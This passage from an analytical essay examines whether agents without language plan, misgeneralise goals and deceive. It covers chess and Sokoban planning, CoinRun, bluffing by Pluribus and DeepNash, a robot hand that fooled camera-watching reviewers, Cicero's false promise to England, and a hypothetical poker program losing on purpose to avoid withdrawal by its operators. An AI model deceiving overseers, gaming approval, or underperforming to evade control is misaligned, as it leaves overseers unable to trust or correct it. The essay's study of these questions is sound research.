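Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and found that Leela also uses information about the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh. Cruz also tested 609 positions with two roughly equal options. Disrupting Leela's activity at the third move of one option often made it more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing them. How strongly future moves mattered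 varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not rule out that Leela was matching sophisticated patterns instead of planning.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network arrived at the right move and the final layers replaced it. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as it had in the original tests. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and the late layers tended to replace it with a quieter move that protected Leela's king and reduced the opponent's threats. When they made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

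So a network that has a planning mechanism may not act on its plans. This lowers the estimate of how much agency Leela's look-ahead gives it. An overseer who watches only the moves could also miss an ability the network has, even in a model without language.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player has to think ahead because boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure. Unlike Leela, it was not trained to imitate a system that searches.

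For an agent to count as planning, Bush and colleagues require it to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. To look for such plans, they trained probes on the agent's internal activity at each square of the 8-by-8 board. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the agent's activity contained information about its future moves that the probes could not extract from the board alone.

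The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels it first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate, which would be hard to explain if it were only reacting to the current board.

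The most convincing test was to change the plan and see whether the agent followed. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They then added to its internal activity the patterns that their probes associated with "never step here" on the short route and with the first step of the long route. In a second set of levels they did the same for the route of a box. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they inserted patterns from untrained probes. The success rates were as follows:

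| Layer altered | Agent's route, learned patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned patterns did better than the random ones in every layer, although the random patterns' results varied widely from one probe to the next. The agent's plans therefore help to cause its moves. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent forming a new plan when walls appear or disappear partway through a level. This kind of replanning at run time makes agency more worrying for loss of control, although the only obstacles here are walls on a grid.

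The researchers found similar evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning is unusually useful in Sokoban, and the main agent's design suits planning well because it runs several rounds of computation before each move.

### The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin

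An agent can plan or navigate well and still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

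Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies after the game changed, so it had kept its skills. In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so the reward could not teach the agent which one its developers meant. A developer who watched only the training levels would have seen an agent that appeared to be pursuing the coin.

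More varied training largely removes the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

One objection is that the agent had no goal and had merely acquired a habit of moving right and jumping when something was in the way. Langosco and colleagues build an answer into their definition by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. Each explanation gets an average over all candidate rewards or devices, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

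p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices d

Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent earn little reward in the new situation and that p_agent exceed p_device on average. The researchers calculated this in a small grid world. For CoinRun, the evidence comes from observing the agent's behaviour, and habit remains a serious alternative explanation. The agent reached misplaced coins slightly more often than a policy that cannot see the coin would by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent and found a gain of 3.63% over its baseline, but suggests that the agent may just have been better at staying alive.

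The behavior of a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues is harder to explain as a habit. During training, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Because every maze was different, it couldn't get there by repeating a fixed sequence of turns and had to choose turns according to where they led. In another maze, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys had been scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

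The CoinRun agent's goal, if it had one, was still shallow. One part of its network chose actions and another estimated future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The first favoured moving right, while the second responded to a location in the level. The network also had no memory, so it could not have detected a change in its controls and adjusted to it during a level. It would have needed retraining, whereas the Sokoban agent could revise its plans as it went.

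However, people worry about this kind of failure in far more capable systems. Training rewarded one goal but produced an agent that pursued another, without any human language in the data. The agent did not deceive anyone, because it behaved the same way before and after the coin moved and did not know what its developers wanted.

### What a general agent has to know

The chess, Sokoban and CoinRun agents each had one task, and a more flexible agent would have to know more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that someone could extract this model just by observing which actions the agent chooses for which goals.

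The theorem describes an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A table of those probabilities is a world model, since it allows one to predict the results of any sequence of actions. A goal ψ is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent receives the goal together with the history so far and picks an action. It counts as competent if, for every such goal and from every starting state, its chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance:

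P(success at ψ | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(success at ψ)

Here δ is the agent's failure rate compared with a perfect agent. The theorem is that for n > 1 the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P on the right is short for P(s′ | s, a). Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it half the time. A perfect agent that can handle goals 51 steps deep reveals this probability to within 0.1, and one that can handle 201 steps reveals it to within 0.05. If the first agent were only half as successful as a perfect one, the error bound would rise to about 0.14. Long goals therefore force an agent to know its environment well, even if it often fails.

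In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. In the door example, one goal is that the door opens at most r times in n pushes, and the other is that it opens more than r times. As r increases, the first goal becomes more likely to succeed and the second less likely, so the value of r at which the agent switches to the first goal shows roughly how often the door opens. Repeating this for every state and action fills in the whole table. The requirement doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can extract such a model from even a perfect agent of that kind.

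The proof assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which the agent can see the complete state, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. Strictly speaking, chess and Sokoban fail the reachability condition, because captured pieces do not return and a box stuck in a corner cannot be moved out. AlphaZero also pursues a single goal, so even if chess met the conditions, the theorem would not imply that AlphaZero had learned a world model. The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan.

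The theorem only requires an agent to model the states, actions and probabilities of its environment. A warehouse robot has to know what happens when it turns left, but two companies could train identical robots by different methods and the table of probabilities would be the same for both. The theorem therefore does not require either robot to know who trained it, or that it was trained at all. Its assumptions also exclude permanent shutdown, because an agent could not get from that state to any other.

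The exclusion no longer applies once the overseer affects the agent's success. If an inspector regularly stops the robot in one aisle, the inspector's behaviour helps determine whether the robot reaches its goal, so a competent robot has to learn to predict that behaviour. The robot could do this by learning that it regularly gets stopped in that aisle, without any concept of inspection. It might not learn to predict very rare interventions at all, because the theorem allows large relative errors in the probabilities of unlikely events.

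A non-language agent can be highly competent in a closed environment and know nothing about its training, which supports the practical version of the argument from language. But the theorem applies whether an agent learns from text or by acting, so an agent that pursued long-term goals among people would need an accurate model of whatever they did that affected its success, even without language. Such a model would be a step towards situational awareness, though it would not amount to the agent knowing that it is an AI model.

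### Agency that ends with the game

The systems that have shown planning without language are much narrower than the theorem's general agent. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. What each network learned did not carry over to other games, even though the training method did. Attempts to extend self-play beyond games are a better guide to whether that narrowness will last.

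The goals of these agents are equally confined to their games. AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for the result of each game, so it had no incentive to influence anything afterward. The Sokoban agent can replan around a wall but cannot act on the people who put it there. Players of chess, Go and Sokoban also see the complete position, so they have no private information to lie about. In poker, by contrast, each player holds hidden cards, and programs that learn to play well also learn to bluff.

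## Bluffing in poker and Stratego programs

A poker player bluffs by betting on a weak hand in the hope that an opponent with better cards will fold. Programs have learned to do this from self-play alone, without any human language, although people tend to think of bluffing as psychology, a matter of reading other players' faces and controlling one's own. Simple arithmetic explains why programs learn to bluff this way.

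### Why good players bluff

Suppose the pot holds P chips and one player, the bettor, can add a bet of B. The bettor has either the best hand or a worthless one. The other player, the caller, has a middling hand that beats a bluff and nothing else. Folding costs the caller nothing more. Calling wins P + B if the bet is a bluff and loses B if it isn't. If a share q of the bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

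q(P + B) − (1 − q)B

If the bettor bluffs too rarely, this is negative and the caller should always fold, but then the bettor could win more by bluffing more. If the bettor bluffs too often, the caller should always call, and every bluff loses money. Play is stable only when q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives

q = B / (P + 2B)

With 2 chips in the pot and a bet of 1, one bet in four should be a bluff. A bluff wins the pot, P, if the opponent folds and loses the bet, B, if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent calls P/(P + B) of the time, which is two thirds here. At these frequencies neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

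The formula fits the solution to a miniature version of poker that the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved in 1950. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot, receives one card and may bet one more chip, so P = 2 and B = 1. In Kuhn's solution the first player bets a jack with probability a, which can be anything up to one third, bets a king with probability 3a, and never bets a queen. For an opponent holding the queen, the jack and the king are equally likely, so the chance that a bet is a bluff is a/(a + 3a), or one quarter. If the first player doesn't bet, the second player bets every king and one jack in three, and the share of bluffs is again one quarter. The second player calls a bet with every king and one queen in three, so a first player bluffing with a jack gets called two thirds of the time, which also fits.

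When Facebook AI announced the poker program Pluribus, it pointed out that the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, whereas a chess move is equally good however often a player makes it. Good poker players therefore have to randomise. The equations for how often to bluff contain only chips and frequencies, with no term for what the caller believes, so a program that keeps adjusting its frequencies to win more chips could end up bluffing correctly without representing its opponents as having beliefs.

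### How Pluribus learned to bluff

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, presented Pluribus, which plays six-player Texas hold'em with no limit on the size of bets. It learned by self-play, using a method called regret minimisation. Regret measures how much better a player would have done by always choosing one particular action instead of following its actual strategy. After T rounds it is

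R = max over a of Σ [ v(a) − π · v ], summed over the T rounds

where v(a) is what action a would have earned in a round and π · v is what the player's mixture of actions earned on average. A simple way to keep regret low is to choose each action in proportion to the regret that has built up for not choosing it.

This leads to bluffing in Kuhn's game, for example when a program that never bets with a jack faces an opponent that folds every queen and calls with every king. A bluff with the jack would win 2 chips half the time and lose 1 chip the other half, averaging half a chip per hand more than giving up the pot. As its regret for not bluffing builds up, the program starts to bluff. The opponent then accumulates regret for folding its queens, so it calls more often and bluffing becomes less profitable. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies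 of two such programs approach a Nash equilibrium.

Real poker has far more decision points than Kuhn's game, so Pluribus used a version that applies the rule separately at each one and learns from sampled hands. With six players, the proof that this leads to an equilibrium no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat people rather than find an equilibrium, according to *Superhuman AI For Multiplayer Poker* (2019), a summary by the research group VITALab. Pluribus relied on its self-play strategy, which they called the blueprint, to decide its moves only in the first of the four betting rounds. In later rounds it searched for a better strategy during the game, according to passages from the paper quoted in the commentary *Let's Read*.

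They tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, five professionals at a time played against a single copy for 10,000 hands. Carnegie Mellon University, where Sandholm works, said all 13 professionals had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind (a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, according to the technology news site Synced (2019). Professionals regard that as a high win rate, but it is slightly less than two standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, two of the most successful tournament players, each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Pluribus won by 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*.

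Jason Les, one of the professionals, told Synced that Pluribus was "an absolute monster bluffer" and bluffed more efficiently than most people. It had learned to bluff without training on poker books or hands played by humans.

### Concealment in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the enemy flag. Players can see where enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them and the higher rank wins, with a few exceptions. For example, the low-ranking Spy captures the 10, the strongest piece, if the Spy attacks first. There are about 10^66 ways to set up the two armies, compared with about a thousand possible two-card hands in poker.

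Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, presented DeepNash, a neural network that DeepMind trained by self-play without any records of human games. DeepNash does not search through future moves. Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in games with hidden information, because each side keeps adapting to the other's latest habit. To prevent this, the researchers changed the reward r for each move:

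r′ = r − η log[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] + η log[ π_opp(b) / π_ref,opp(b) ]

π(a) is the probability that the player chooses move a, and π_ref(a) is the probability of that move under a fixed reference policy. The first logarithm penalises the player for choosing a move with higher probability than the reference policy does. The second penalises the opponent in the same way, which adds to the player's reward, and η sets the strength of both effects. With these rewards, learning converges instead of cycling. The resulting policy becomes the next reference, and in simple games repeating this process provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

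DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website for board games, in April 2022. This placed it third on the site, both for the year and all-time. Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from these games. In one, DeepNash chased an enemy 8 with a hidden Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as a player would with a 10. The opponent steered the chase towards its Spy to capture the supposed 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Perolat and colleagues call this a positive bluff, since the piece appears stronger than it is. In a negative bluff, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

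The two bluffs depend on each other, much as value bets and bluffs do in poker. Opponents would not have attacked the 10 if DeepNash chased only with strong pieces, or run from the Scout if it chased only with weak ones.

DeepNash also gives up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but its policy ruled that move out, probably because the capture would have shown the opponent where the 9 was. In another, it had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed and DeepNash's had not.

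The researchers say they use words like "deception" because a human observer naturally would. According to Guinness, in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, they also think such words might refer to mental states that DeepNash cannot have. Still, besides the board, the network receives a record of what the opponent could have worked out about DeepNash's own pieces. The programmers later added a rule to improve this record. For example, a piece that passes up a safe chance to capture a 9 is probably not the 10. The rule helped mainly by keeping better track of what the human knew, and it prevented some bluffs that contradicted earlier moves. The opponent's knowledge therefore influences how DeepNash bluffs, although people chose to include it and wrote the code that calculates it.

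DeepNash's ranking probably overstates how well it played. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and that its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash later won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it there won. The criticism comes from a team with a rival program, but the match records support it.

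The results of their own program, Ataraxos, are less open to doubt. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Players found Ataraxos's pieces hard to identify. It used some bluffs less often than people do, and tried others that people consider too risky.

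Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves, using a separate network to estimate the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Strong bluffing does not seem to depend on that network. Sokota and colleagues first tested the program without search, and so without the network, in Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side in which bluffing matters more. It still won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. However, its input did include a rough calculation of what the opponent could infer about its pieces, as DeepNash's did.

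Training a program like this is now cheap. Training DeepNash would have cost $3 million or more at 2025 prices, while training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Ataraxos's main training run used 16 H100 chips for a week, which is roughly 1% of the compute ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Programs have also reached superhuman play in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes one that plays a form of chess in which players cannot see the whole board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes another that plays an online war game and was trained for a week on four chips.

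### Whether a bluff is deception

Park and colleagues count Pluribus among their examples of deceptive AI. In one hand, it did not have the best cards but made a large bet, which usually signals a strong hand, and the professionals folded. Park and colleagues ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, and a bluff meets that standard. It also fits their broader definition, because opponents regularly misjudge the program's hand and the program wins more as a result.

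One objection is that a bluff is just a randomised action in a game where everyone has agreed to such actions, and nobody takes a bet as a promise. A good opponent also understands the program's strategy correctly. In Kuhn's game, a player with the queen initially gives the other player an even chance of holding the jack, then lowers that estimate to one quarter after a bet. When the bet is a bluff, the new estimate is further from the truth, but over many bets it is exactly right, because one bet in four is a bluff. A player who is uncertain about each hand but correct about the average is hardly being systematically deceived in the usual sense.

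This reply works better for ideal players than for real ones. The person who brought up a Spy to catch DeepNash's "10" did not have a well-calibrated estimate, or at least acted on a false guess and was worse off for it. The rules allow such tricks, which affects whether anyone has been wronged but not what the opponent believed. These programs therefore do deceive under the broader definition.

Whether a bluff counts as deception is less obvious under Ward and colleagues' stricter definition. As with the car dealer's odometer, the test is whether the act would be pointless if the victim already believed the falsehood. Suppose the player with the queen is already convinced that the bluffer holds the king. The bluffer still has to bet, because without a bet the players compare cards and the jack loses. By this test, the bluffer intends to make the opponent fold, and the false belief only helps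 to bring this about.

The Stratego bluffs might be more likely to pass the test, because much of the game consists of managing what the opponent knows. Researchers could check by altering the part of DeepNash's input that records the opponent's knowledge. If DeepNash stopped chasing the 8 with its Scout when the input showed that the opponent had identified the Scout, the chase would depend on the opponent's ignorance. It would be harder to show that DeepNash was trying to create a particular false belief, because the chase may also have served to drive the 8 away.

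Misleading somebody doesn't require language. Through self-play, these programs learned behaviour that works by giving opponents false beliefs, and at least two of them take into account what opponents can know. It is still disputed whether creating false beliefs is itself one of the programs' aims.

### Agents that earn rewards for misleading others

The answer is clearer in one experiment, because the researchers directly rewarded agents for causing false beliefs in others. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game called Rescue the General, which resembles party games such as Werewolf, where some players conceal which side they are on. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot him. A green lumberjack's only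 goal is to cut down trees. The red soldier can see everyone's team, while the others have to guess from behaviour. The soldiers can communicate only by moving and shooting.

Red agents in one group received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about their role. To calculate it, the agent estimated how an observer would interpret each action:

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ π_z(a) · P(z), summed over the roles z

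bonus = −log ρ

The term π_z(a) is the probability the observer would give to action a if the agent had role z, and P(z) is the probability the observer currently gives to that role. All these quantities are the agent's guesses about the observer. Suppose the observer would expect a red soldier to fire 80% of the time in this situation, and the average soldier, weighting each role by P(z), to fire 40% of the time. Firing then makes ρ equal to 2, so the observer would double the probability it gives to the soldier being red, and the agent loses log 2, or about 0.69. An action half as likely from a red soldier as from the average soldier would earn the agent about 0.69.

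This comes close to meeting the stricter definition. The agent earns almost nothing for trying to fool a player who has already identified it, and it has no reason to keep up the pretence when nobody could interpret the action as red. In Aitchison and colleagues' comparison, blue agents gave the correct role an average probability of 62% against red agents trained with the bonus and 71% against the others. They would have scored 66% by ignoring everyone's behaviour and counting the players on each team. But each group had only four training runs, and the margins of error overlap.

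Deception raised red's average score only from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is +10. Without the bonus, red agents did not learn to mislead anyone, even though hiding their role should have helped. The researchers suggest that deception was either less useful in this game than they had expected or too hard to discover by trial and error. The green agents became harder to identify even though they never received a bonus, probably because red had learned to pass for green and blue had therefore started shooting at green soldiers.

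Poker programs discover bluffing on their own because a bluff is easy to try and can be rewarded within a single hand. Disguise over a long series of moves seems much harder to discover. The experiment shows that an agent without language can learn from a reward based on what others believe about it. However, people designed that reward, and they had already worked out what a false belief is and how to measure one. The part of the network that estimated other players' beliefs was also needed only during training, so the finished agents may have kept the habit of acting unlike red without the reasoning behind it.

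### From opponents to overseers

All these programs mislead other players. A program without language can also learn behavior that gives its overseer a false belief. Park and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained to grasp a ball, using human reviewers' approval as the reward. The reviewers watched through a single camera. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the reviewers approved. The program had found a position that earned reward, and as Park and colleagues note, it did not need to be aware of any reviewer to do so.

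The reviewers were still misled, but this kind of failure is fairly easy to fix. A second camera would expose the trick, and the program would not understand why its reward had dropped. A system that understood what the cameras were for could look for a spot that neither covered. To deceive an overseer deliberately, a system would need a goal that extends beyond the game, knowledge that an overseer exists, and some idea of what the overseer checks.

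Pluribus has no long-term goal. It plays to win chips, and its operators' opinion of it doesn't affect the outcome of a hand. But a developer could change this without adding any language. If a poker program were rewarded for its total winnings over a year, and its operators withdrew any copy that won suspiciously often, losing some hands on purpose could increase its reward. Pluribus's lack of a long-term goal is therefore weak support for the argument that strategic deception requires language.

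Knowing that an overseer exists is harder than knowing about an opponent, who is part of the game. The programmers of DeepNash and Ataraxos even supplied an estimate of what the opponent could know. Neither program receives information about the people who train it, who can end the training run or change the reward but are not part of the game. A program could learn of them only through their effects, and a change in the rewards looks much the same whether a person or the environment caused it.

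The hardest part of deceiving an overseer may be working out what it checks, because learning to bluff takes an enormous amount of practice. Ataraxos played 163 million games in its main training run, and DeepNash played about 5.5 billion. A bad bluff could lose them at most one game, and the next began immediately. Human overseers inspect a system far less often, and a system they catch misleading them may not get another attempt. Language models can avoid this difficulty because they can read descriptions of safety tests before facing one. For systems without language, the lack of practice is a good reason to expect that deceiving people about a safety test will remain much harder than bluffing. The reason is weaker when the overseer is a program that checks the system throughout training, because the system then gets as much practice against its overseer as Pluribus got against its opponents.

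## Diplomacy programs with and without messages

Poker and Stratego programs can mislead only through bets and moves. In the board game Diplomacy, players also mislead each other in conversation, but they sometimes play a version without messages. In 2022, Meta researchers presented a strong program for each version. The two programs share much of their planning method, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of what language adds to deception.

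In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins, though many games end in a draw. Every turn, all players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Players therefore need allies, although only one of them can win. In the usual version, they negotiate in private before writing their orders, but no promise is binding, and sudden attacks on allies, called stabs, are common. In the version without messages, players signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

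### Diplodocus, which plays without messages

Self-play works badly in this game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that players who need to cooperate can do so under many conventions, and copies of a program may settle on ones that no human uses. An earlier program, DORA, learned without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy and did well in the full game against copies of itself, but badly against players who behaved like people.

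For their new program, Diplodocus, the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the moves in human games. They call its policy the anchor, τ. Diplodocus then improved by self-play in which each player maximised

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected score of policy π, D measures how far π departs from the anchor, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

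τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the action's expected score. Suppose people in some position make a safe move 90% of the time and stab an ally 10% of the time, and the stab would add 0.02 to the expected score, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. The formula gives the stab a probability of 12% if λ is 0.1, 45% if λ is 0.01, and almost 100% if λ is 0.001. When Diplodocus plans a turn, it assumes that the players have a range of λ values, but it uses a very low one to choose its own orders. In effect, it expects fairly human behaviour from the others and looks for the most profitable response.

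The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An average player would score one seventh, or about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% over 50 games each, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The standard errors were 4 percentage points, too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd.

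DORA's network had the same architecture as Diplodocus's, so it mainly lacked knowledge of how people play. Diplodocus learned this from records of moves, which contain no words. This weakens the premise that knowledge about people has to come from language, although Diplodocus learned only how people give orders to armies and fleets on a board.

Players can also mislead through orders alone. Three experts reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. One complained that another program, BRBot, signalled friendship to every neighbour while remaining ready to stab any of them, which seemed "a little duplicitous". But nobody measured how often the programs did this, or tested whether they sent friendly signals to make a later attack easier.

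Agents can also break explicit promises without using English. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), Diplomacy agents could agree on formal contracts about their joint plans. They did better than agents that could not negotiate, but were vulnerable to agents that broke contracts. Breaking a contract gave a much smaller advantage when the other agents tended to punish it.

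### How Cicero connects plans and messages

Cicero plays the full game in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes its three main parts: a planner, a language model and a set of filters.

The planner predicts the other players' moves with a method similar to Diplodocus's, but its predictions also depend on the conversation so far. It keeps track of who has seen which messages, so it does not predict that a victim will prepare for an attack that Cicero has arranged privately with another player. It then chooses the orders that should score best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit Cicero's messages.

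The language model receives Cicero's planned orders, along with the orders it should encourage the recipient to give, and writes a message to match. The researchers trained the model, which has 2.7 billion weights, first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages that people sent in Diplomacy games. To teach it to match messages to plans, they had to label each human message with a plan. If they had used the orders that players actually gave, the model would have learned from players' lies to pair hostile plans with friendly messages. They instead used another model, trained only on conversations that seemed truthful, to label each message with the orders it implied.

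The filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict Cicero's plan, or would probably lower its score by changing what the other players do. In a small test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of them. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Nobody had told the opponents that they were playing a program, and no message sent during play suggested that anyone had noticed.

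### The promise to England

Meta's researchers wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues dispute this, citing transcripts of its games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if another power moved into that sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero planned the attack before reassuring England, so it could not simply have changed its mind afterwards.

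The attack itself came from the planner, the only part of Cicero that chooses orders. The planner favored orders consistent with its promises, but only very weakly. It added 0.003 · log τ(a) to the value of each set of orders, where τ(a) is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. If a promise made a stab 100 times less likely than keeping the agreement, the stab's relative value would fall by only about 0.014, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. The planner would still favor the stab if it raised the expected score by more than that.

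The false reassurance is harder to attribute to the planner, because it gave the language model only lists of orders, which could not include a promise to defend England if somebody else attacked. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero also modeled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, not how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The planner therefore could not have worked out how to win England's trust now and exploit it several turns later.

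The promise more likely came from the language model's training on human messages. The researchers mention that people rarely reveal a hostile plan honestly, so the model would have had few honest examples to follow when given one. The filter for harmful messages may also have contributed, because a frank warning to England would probably have lowered Cicero's expected score. That filter is the part of Cicero most like strategic deception, since it selected messages by how they would influence other players, but it could only reject messages, not invent lies.

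This explanation is an inference from Cicero's design. Testing it would require knowing the plan behind each message to England, but Park and colleagues' account covers only the messages. Cicero's behavior still fits their broader definition of deception. Applying the stricter definition would require treating the planner, the language model and the filter as a single agent, and it is unclear whether that agent sent the promise because England would believe it.

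Another lie almost certainly came from the language model alone. After Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Cicero's plans consisted of military orders, so they couldn't have called for that excuse. But a model that imitates people would naturally produce it, much as one of Šekrst's chatbots described an ordinary human day when asked for its diary. The reply shows that language lets a program mislead people about itself, whereas Diplodocus has no way to say anything about itself. It doesn't show that Cicero knew it was a program and wanted to hide the fact.

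### How much talking helped Cicero

Cicero's league results do not show whether it won through negotiation or through better moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first tested this in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages, which were either ordinary English messages, only those about moves, or random messages from old games. The most successful kind gained just 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

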